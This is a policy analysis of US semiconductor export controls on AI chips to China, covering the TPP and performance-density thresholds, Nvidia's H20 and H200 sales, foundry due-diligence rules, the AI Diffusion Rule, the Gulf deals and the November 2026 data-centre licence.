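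The Dutch government objects above all to American rules on Dutch exports. Stanciuc reports that its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Its foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands was trying to stop the bill. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) says that major EU powers and the European Commission support the Dutch. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at stake.

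Europeans also dispute the priorities behind the bill. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) cites an analysis that Europe's main security problem is Russia. It also quotes the Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis, who thinks it makes no sense for Washington to block European machines while US firms sell AI chips to China. Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s there, according to Eastland, but it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

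The United States can probably make ASML and Tokyo Electron comply with its controls for a while, because they would struggle to build their machines without American parts and software. But forcing them would give them a reason to design machines that don't need those parts, and allied governments a reason to help. A more immediate weakness is that Chinese fabs would have five to eight months during negotiations to buy machines and spare parts, and their stockpiling of Korean memory suggests that they would do so.

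### What China makes itself

Estimates of Chinese output differ partly because some are given in dies, some in packaged chips and others in computing power. Each Huawei Ascend 910C contains two dies, so its die count is twice its chip count.

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with Huawei's plans, that the company aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Both targets depend on SMIC's production. TrendForce (2025) cites a finding that a 910C reaches 60% of an H100's performance. If that ratio held across workloads, the planned 910Cs would equal about 360,000 H100s, or roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

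SemiAnalysis bases its estimates on factory capacity and what it calls conservative assumptions about yield, the share of dies that work. It forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre class and better would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Design & Reuse reports another SemiAnalysis estimate, that Huawei had enough dies from SMIC and its TSMC stock to make 805,000 910Cs a year.

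SMIC does not publish its yields. TrendForce cites the view that SMIC's reliance on DUV machines probably lowers them, and Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets far fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does from equivalent processes. Tom's Hardware also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three for similar TSMC chips. New capacity therefore takes most of a year to affect sales.

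Even with poor yields, SMIC could make enough dies for Huawei's plan. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and only 30% of them work, it yields 24 good dies. A tenth of SMIC's forecast 2026 capacity, or 6,000 wafers a month, would then produce about 1.7 million good dies a year, slightly more than Huawei's highest target. Other Chinese designers such as Cambricon also compete for these wafers, but SMIC could serve several of them.

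Memory is the tighter limit. Each 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so making 805,000 chips a year would take about 6.4 million stacks. At that rate, the 11.4 million stacks from Samsung would last only 21 months. Domestic supply depends largely on CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory. Wccftech reports that CXMT lacks equipment for turning this memory into HBM, but also cites a SemiAnalysis prediction that China could make HBM3E, a recent generation, by 2026. Huawei has announced HBM developed with CXMT, but neither company has shown how many stacks it can produce.

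Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output of computing power from the performance of each chip and the number Huawei can make, and treats high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main constraint. It estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be under 4% of Nvidia's, including chips made with stockpiled memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Because Nvidia's output is growing fast, a constant 1% would still mean more Chinese compute each year.

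These estimates are compatible. SemiAnalysis finds that China can make many processor dies, and Epoch AI finds that it cannot equip most of them with good memory. For a coalition that wants to limit China's output in the next two years, the best link to control appears to be HBM and the tools used to make it. Lithography will matter more once Chinese memory improves.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

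Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that tighter limits would make Chinese companies build their own machines sooner. ASML would lose sales under the limits, but he has a point about incentives. A Chinese fab that can buy the best foreign tool has little reason to try a worse domestic one, and toolmakers improve by working with demanding customers. Consistent with this, Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms increased research after the US controls. The Decoder reports that Huawei has also set up a toolmaking company, SiCarrier.

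Others reply that China had already chosen self-sufficiency. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, aimed to supply 70% of core components and materials domestically by 2025. SMIC was making a simple 7-nanometre chip by summer 2022, before the October controls. But the United States had by then imposed narrower restrictions on Huawei and SMIC, so this progress can't show what China would have done without any controls.

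Both accounts can be true. State policy supplied money before 2022, and the controls then gave Chinese suppliers customers who had no other options. But more effort does not necessarily produce more chips. Wccftech reports that Beijing has been pressing for looser controls on HBM equipment, which suggests that the restrictions hurt Chinese memory makers more than they help them.

The argument is also stronger against controls on chips than against controls on tools. An imported Nvidia chip takes a sale from Huawei, while an imported lithography machine helps SMIC make more chips for Huawei. A government worried mainly about Chinese self-sufficiency could therefore sell some chips and withhold the machines, which is roughly the American position that Groothuis calls a double standard. Selling machines would slow China's toolmakers, but it would also let China make more AI chips now.

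### Checking who a fab is working for

Some of the chips counted as Chinese output used dies made in Taiwan. Particle News, a news digest, reports that analysts estimate Huawei acquired nearly 3 million TSMC dies through the chip designer Sophgo before TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, about two and a half times the production planned for 2026. Controls on lithography and SMIC had no effect on these dies because TSMC, the coalition's leading fab, made them.

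In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a due-diligence rule to keep contract chipmakers, or foundries, from being tricked into making controlled chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how this could happen. A designer might misstate a chip's performance, and its contract might forbid the foundry from examining the design file. Even with the file, the foundry could find performance hard to judge. An earlier warning sign covered chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. A customer could also order a die that looked harmless and have another company package it into a controlled chip.

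The rule therefore reversed the default, so BIS now presumes that certain logic chips made with advanced processes are controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption. A foundry knows which process it used and can check the transistor count with the packaging company, so neither has to rely on the designer's word about performance.

The 2025 rule offered three ways out:

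- The designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has put it on a list of low-risk companies, or "authorized", a temporary status for companies that meet conditions on location and reporting.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it is below a transistor limit. The basic limit is 30 billion, according to the law firm WSGR, with a separate test for chips without HBM.
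- An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes.

Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China warned in a letter that this left foundries unsure whether the foundry rule still required them to check unpackaged dies going to unapproved designers outside China. He wrote that such exports had already supplied Huawei on a very large scale.

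The November 2026 rule settled the question and closed two of the ways for many designers to avoid the restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says attestations by foundries and packaging companies no longer work if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized. A foundry needs a licence to supply a controlled advanced chip to a designer that is neither, whatever the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

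Before November, a start-up in Singapore ordering a 25-billion-transistor chip from TSMC could have overcome the presumption by having an approved packaging company verify the transistor count. That no longer works. The start-up cannot become authorized either, since that status is open only to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of favoured countries, according to Holland & Knight. It has to win approval, or TSMC has to get a licence. A German start-up can still use the old attestation if its parent company is German, but not if its parent is in Shenzhen.

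The change makes a repeat of the Sophgo affair harder, since a Chinese designer can no longer rely on a transistor count. It also burdens honest companies, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved. A buyer working for Huawei could still set up a design company in a favoured country and hide who owns it, so the foundry's check is limited by the ownership records it can obtain.

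## Setting performance thresholds and deciding what may still be sold

A coalition that controls finished chips has to state which ones need a licence, using criteria an exporter can check against a datasheet. The United States sets limits on two specifications, and Nvidia has designed several products to fall just below them.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The first number is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it in entry 3A090 of the control list:

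TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

To calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), an exporter uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule counts only the ordinary "dense" figure. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 2,370.

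The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. This area includes only dies with modern, non-planar transistors, but it includes any circuits on them that the designer has switched off. The H100 and H20 use the same 814 mm² die, but their TPPs differ, so their densities are about 19.4 and 2.9 respectively.

Without a density test, a designer could avoid a TPP limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800, but a buyer could put four of them in a server and lose little performance. The smaller chip would still have a density of 19.4, which is high enough to put it on the control list.

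The table shows how the two numbers work together for data-centre chips, using the text of 3A090 that BIS published in February 2025. The November 2026 rule amended the control list and changed which destinations exporters need a licence for, so a company classifying a chip today should check the current entry.

| TPP | Not listed in 3A090 | Lower tier (3A090.b) | Upper tier (3A090.a) |
|---|---|---|---|
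| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

An upper-tier data-centre chip needs an individual licence for China. A lower-tier one may qualify for a licence exception, but the exporter must notify BIS in advance if the chip is going to China. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are listed only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

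The H100 is far into the upper tier. The H20's TPP is just over 1% below 2,400, so its density limit is 3.2, and its density of 2.9 keeps it off the list. If Nvidia had put the same processing power on a die smaller than about 740 mm², the density would have reached 3.2 and the H20 would have needed a licence. The H20 stayed off the list partly because Nvidia used a very large die and left much of it idle.

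### Why memory bandwidth matters

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates and ignores memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. Bandwidth matters most when someone runs a finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. With few users, the processor is idle most of the time while the weights load.

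The H20 has 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but its maximum speed when generating text for a single user is about a fifth higher. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 70 gigabytes of weights, and the chip must read all of them to generate each token. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to 48.

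When many people use the model at once, the chip can read the weights once to generate a token for each of them. With enough users, the processor's speed becomes the limit. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H20 cannot exceed roughly 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 simultaneous users and can reach 14,000 tokens a second with more. These are theoretical ceilings that leave out the memory traffic for each user's conversation. Including that traffic would favor the H20.

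Training a model is also less distinct from running one than it used to be. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them write many trial answers, which depends on memory bandwidth too.

3A090.c, the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), exempts memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. Under the control list alone, a Chinese company could buy an H20 containing stacks of HBM that it could not buy separately.

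### How each threshold shaped the next product

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the first rule in October 2022. It controlled a chip only if the chip had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 was just above the first limit and exactly at the second.

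Nvidia needed to get below only one of the thresholds. Within about a month it had announced the A800, an A100 with a slower interconnect, and in 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 2,000 |
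| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

A slow interconnect hampers a large training run, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Engineers can partly work around this by scheduling calculations to run while data is moving. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

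BIS revised the limits a year later. The October 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) replaced the old four-part paragraph with two simpler ones. It dropped the interconnect test, made TPP alone enough to control a chip, and used density to catch smaller chips. These changes brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia responded with the H20, which matches the H100's interconnect and exceeds its memory bandwidth but has much less processing power. The company also released the RTX 4090 D for China, a slightly slower version of its top gaming card with a TPP just under 4,800.

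### Lessons for writing a threshold

Chip designers will design up to any published limit and improve whatever the rule doesn't restrict. In 2022 that was effectively processing power, because Nvidia could avoid the controls by reducing interconnect speed alone. After 2023 it was memory. Whoever drafts a threshold should start with the work they want to restrict, identify the chip properties that limit it, and then estimate what the best chip just under the threshold could do. BIS could have made this estimate for the H20 before any such chip existed.

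How a rule combines its limits matters as much as where it sets them. If a rule controls only chips that exceed limit A *and* limit B, a designer can avoid it by reducing whichever property is easier to sacrifice, whereas a rule that controls chips exceeding A *or* B forces the designer to reduce both. However, an "or" rule catches more harmless products, such as a graphics card with fast memory, and every added parameter gives exporters more to measure.

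A fixed threshold also falls further behind the best chips each year. The best chip on sale in 2022 had a TPP of roughly 4,800, which is less than a seventh of what Nvidia's Blackwell B200 offers. A fixed threshold suits a government that wants the largest possible lead, but one that only wants to stay a generation or two ahead would have to raise the threshold regularly and should say in advance how it will do so.

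BIS can also write to a company to require a licence for a particular product without changing the list, as it did with the H20. A letter is quick and gives competitors no new threshold to design around, but it leaves buyers and allied governments unsure what BIS will restrict next.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia received the letter in April 2025. It required a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with matching memory or interconnect bandwidth, so BIS had by then recognised that TPP does not measure bandwidth. In July the administration changed its mind and told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says no Blackwell chips to be sold to China* reported in November 2025 that the 15% share would also apply to the B30A, a rumoured chip with half the performance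 of Nvidia's B300. The B30A would have needed a licence, because half the B300's performance is still several times the TPP threshold of 4,800, although the article described the chip as meeting export control requirements.

By then the Chinese government was itself discouraging purchases. Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips* reports that the government warned state-linked firms against buying Nvidia chips, citing security, and urged them to buy domestic chips such as Huawei's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. A few weeks later President Trump said that only American customers should have Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's best.

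On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China the H200 and the MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. It has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) and a fifth more memory bandwidth, so the decision went well beyond restoring H20 sales.

### The January 2026 licensing rule

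The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the announcement in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule kept the thresholds in 3A090 and added a second, higher set of limits for case-by-case review of applications for China and Macau. A chip qualifies for that review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so officials evidently set the limits to fit products they had already decided to allow.

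This time a chip that exceeds either limit loses the easier treatment, and the limits take memory into account. BIS also made it hard to design a new chip to fit within them. The chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports of it to China may not exceed 50% of the amount its maker has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China gets no allowance.

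The cap allows more exports than it appears to. It is based on total American sales since the product's launch, so a company that had already sold 1.6 million units at home could apply to export 800,000 at once. It also applies to each product separately, so a second eligible chip would bring a second allowance, and the rule sets no limit on the total that China receives.

Besides the promises about American supply described earlier, an applicant has to meet several conditions:

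- An independent American laboratory checks the specifications of every shipment on US soil, usually by testing a sample.
- The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, nor may such users reach them remotely.
- The buyer describes its physical security and how it screens customers. The applicant gives BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places.
- A cloud company using the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

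The laboratory test is easy to enforce because it happens before the chip is exported. The other promises concern conduct inside China, which BIS has little chance of checking.

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a shipment straight from Taiwan to China, so the chips have to enter the United States first, where the government collects the 25% as an import tariff. The tariff avoids a legal problem with the earlier revenue share, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. BIS also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia, which American officials could have inspected more easily.

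### How many H200s reached China

The United States approved the sale of 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman and reported in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Far fewer were delivered. In July 2026 the under secretary in charge of BIS called H200 exports "minimal".

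Chinese policy seems to be the main reason. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in the week BIS issued the rule that China was "rejecting" the H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

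Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this covers all licensed Hopper products and that Nvidia has not said how much came from the H200. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, which is consistent with the reported sales only if Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters or had not yet counted them as sales. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as having reached China, although Beijing has not let it into the mainland.

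On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and did not expect further sales. She gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said China had largely refused delivery before that.

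Later that week Trump said he might approve Blackwell sales too. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* quotes him as saying he would allow them in "two years or three years", when something newer had replaced them. He called the chips already approved "semi-obsolete". Allowing sales of chips once they are outdated is close to the sliding scale that the Biden administration abandoned in 2022. Trump's commitment is also weak, because his term ends in January 2029, 26 months after he spoke.

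Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Like the MATCH Act, it is due to pass as part of the annual defence bill but is not yet law. If it passes this month, the 18-month minimum would end around mid-2028, before the earliest date Trump mentioned.

### The case for selling older chips

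Huang argues that refusing to sell chips to China gives the market there to competitors. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country". Part of his reasoning is that most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large body of code to another chip is slow and expensive. While Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers to learn from and less money for its next chip, and the United States could still threaten to cut off their access to Nvidia's chips later.

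Administration officials have made a similar case. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release in January that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In November, Trump called selling the less advanced chips "a good thing", CBS News reported.

A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in at most $600 million a quarter. Nvidia's gain depends on whether it has chips to spare. According to The Vanguard USA, Kress said the backlog of orders for newer chips was large enough for the November rule to have no effect on total revenue. A company that can sell all its chips outside China gains little from selling to China, except where older products such as the H200 use factory capacity that newer ones do not need.

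### The case against

Opponents of sales base their case on China's shortage of compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the crucial question was whether China could get millions of chips, and that the United States should ban the H20 as well. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting sales because it competes with Chinese developers, as Nvidia has in selling. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman with no such stake, told Fox News, "We are arming China by selling these chips."

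The quantities support Amodei's concern. Epoch AI's estimates, given earlier, imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so delivering all 880,000 approved chips would have raised the total by more than 40%. Huawei's planned output of the 910C in 2026 would have added much less. Nvidia's reported sales might represent 80,000 chips, which would have added about 4%.

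Critics also doubt that sales create lasting dependence. A Chinese company can use H200s now and move to Huawei chips later, and its government has made clear that it should. The uncertainty of American supply gives it another reason to prepare for that move, since Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months.

### Which facts would decide between them

The effect of selling H200s to China depends mostly on whether Huawei can sell every chip it makes. If it can, an imported H200 takes no sale from Huawei and adds its full computing power to China's total. If Huawei has chips left over, China needs imports less, and each H200 replaces a domestic chip, which hurts Huawei and adds less compute. Huawei is currently short of memory and Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power, so the first case looks much closer to the truth.

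The effect of legal sales also depends on what buyers would have done otherwise. An H200 that replaces a smuggled or rented chip adds little compute, and there is a record of where it went. If smugglers' prices and Chinese demand for foreign data centres both fell after legal sales began, that would suggest licensed chips were replacing other sources.

Dependence is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. If sales work as Huang expects, Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips should keep training their main models on them and put little effort into making their code run on Huawei's. If they use Nvidia chips for the hardest work but still adapt their code to Huawei's, the United States is supplying compute without gaining much influence.

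Beijing's import limits make that second outcome more likely. Beijing let several large companies import about 10,000 H200s each, enough for a substantial training run, and held back the hundreds of thousands that might have competed with Huawei. The January rule let Washington cap how many chips China could buy, but not make China buy enough to become dependent. On the evidence so far, the case for selling is weak if a government wants to slow Huawei. It is stronger if the government wants leverage in negotiations, provided it keeps the quantities small and gets something specific in return.

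## Applying chip controls in countries that have not joined

The licensing policy for China covers only chips shipped there openly. A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia or rent servers in Thailand, and smugglers bring chips in without a licence. To restrict these routes, the United States has to control goods that are already abroad and belong to companies under another government's law.

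### How US law follows a chip abroad

Under the foreign direct product rule, US law applies to a foreign-made chip if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment derives from them. Nearly every advanced fab has such equipment, so the rule covers almost any leading AI chip, including one from a designer with no American business. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a softer version. When BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls.

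Under the de minimis test, a foreign product generally comes under US law if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. Suppose a French company sells equipment for $10 million that includes $2 million of controlled American parts. The share is 20%, so the company can sell it to most countries without regard to US rules. An AI server would usually exceed the threshold because the chips account for most of its price.

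A third kind of rule depends on who owns the buyer. Since 2023 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, wherever the company operates. BIS also tried to extend the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods, to the affiliates of listed companies. BIS (2025) then suspended that change until 9 November 2026, or later if it extends the suspension.

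End-use controls depend on what the seller knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the controls by asking no questions. BIS can also require a licence for a particular customer or use by letter, as it did for the H20.

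These rules give BIS formal jurisdiction. A data-centre company in Johor with no American property has little to fear from an American court, but it needs Nvidia's next chips, and BIS can stop it from getting them. This threat works only while few comparable chips are available from non-American suppliers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set one worldwide policy with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence for advanced chips everywhere by default, then eased the requirement according to the country and the buyer. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the main compliance date as 15 May 2025, and January 2026 for the security standards for approved data-centre operators. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect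 AI*, the rule was meant to let countries and companies that accepted security conditions have large clusters of chips, while keeping advanced AI from malicious users.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- The first held the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Germany. Companies based there could buy chips with few restrictions.
- The second held most of the world, including India, Brazil, Singapore, the Gulf states and several EU members such as Poland. Each country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP for each H100, that is 50,000 chips.
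- The third held the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where BIS would presume refusal.

Some purchases did not count towards a national cap. A customer in a second-tier country could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under an exception for small orders. A large cloud company from a first-tier country could get a general approval if it kept at least three quarters of its AI compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. A second-tier government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

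The AI Diffusion Rule's caps limited the total chips that could accumulate in one country, regardless of who owned them or what the owners promised. Its successors have no such limit. The caps also explain much of the opposition to the rule. India and Poland had done nothing to help China, but the rule rationed their chips because some might be diverted. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

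The replacement took 18 months, and the announcement left doubt about older rules that the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this doubt created an opening for Chinese companies outside China to obtain chips, and that nobody has established how many they obtained. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that the ownership test predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* adds that BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had. A decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, added to the confusion (Holland & Knight, 2026), although the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

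### Deals with the Gulf states

The administration negotiated with the Gulf states one at a time. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on an AI cooperation framework. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to allow up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, subject to security and reporting conditions. Even if each chip had only the TPP of the older B200, about 36,000, each approval would allow up to 1.26 billion TPP, more than the 790 million the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country over three years.

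In July 2026 the United States wrote the Emirati arrangement into its regulations. BIS (2026) moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra controls and into a group of close partners. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*, BIS cited the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion. Exports of advanced chips to the UAE still need licences, except those to the Emirati government and a list of approved companies.

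Approval can also depend on ownership. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), some listed entities will lose their eligibility if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 10, 2027". Certain American AI companies are already on the list, and others in the UAE can ask BIS to add them.

Such a deal lets the United States ask for things it could not get through a general rule, such as inspection rights, investment or reduced ties to Chinese suppliers. It also gives the United States bargaining power, because it has something to offer and can withdraw it. But the terms differ for every country, and a government that has worked on export enforcement may see a richer neighbour get better ones. Malaysia and Singapore could interpret the rule that followed in this way.

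### The data-centre licence of November 2026

The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* has been in force since 19 November 2026. Its main new measure is an end-use control on data centres. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to Chinese companies or others from the restricted group. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) says BIS will judge applications case by case.

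For the H100, the limit works out as

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is about 330 B200 chips, which fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. WilmerHale calls this notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let a customer order more than twice that amount without a licence.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, according to DeepSeek. The H800 matches the H100's TPP, so a company that rented 760 chips, just under the limit, could repeat the run in about 3,670 hours, or five months. V3 was close to the best open-weight models when it appeared at the end of 2024, but a leading model of 2026 takes far more compute. The limit is therefore tight enough to block frontier training at any one site, but it leaves room for training older kinds of model and running a modest commercial service.

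Several details decide how much the control catches.

**Linked sites.** Data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". This stops an operator from staying under the limit by dividing one cluster among several buildings. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power that separate Chinese customers use. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s at one site to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has 6.3 million TPP, about half the limit, and together they have 19 million. The operator needs a licence only if the three companies' use is added together.

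The control also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the compute to train a model for a Chinese company or to provide a model to one. A cloud operator therefore has to know what its customers sell and to whom. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects many operators to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

A supplier must ask how the data centre screens its customers and whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. This provision is strong where the local government does not cooperate, because BIS does not have to prove what happened inside the data centre.

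An operator that lawfully imports chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. According to National Law Review, suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this. The de minimis test does not apply to this control, so American chips remain subject to it even when they are built into a foreign product.

If the supplier reports the arrangement, operators need no licence for compute used only for recommendation systems, such as those that rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new text, images or code. Katten found that the introduction to the rule contradicts this exemption, because it says that operators serving recommendation systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

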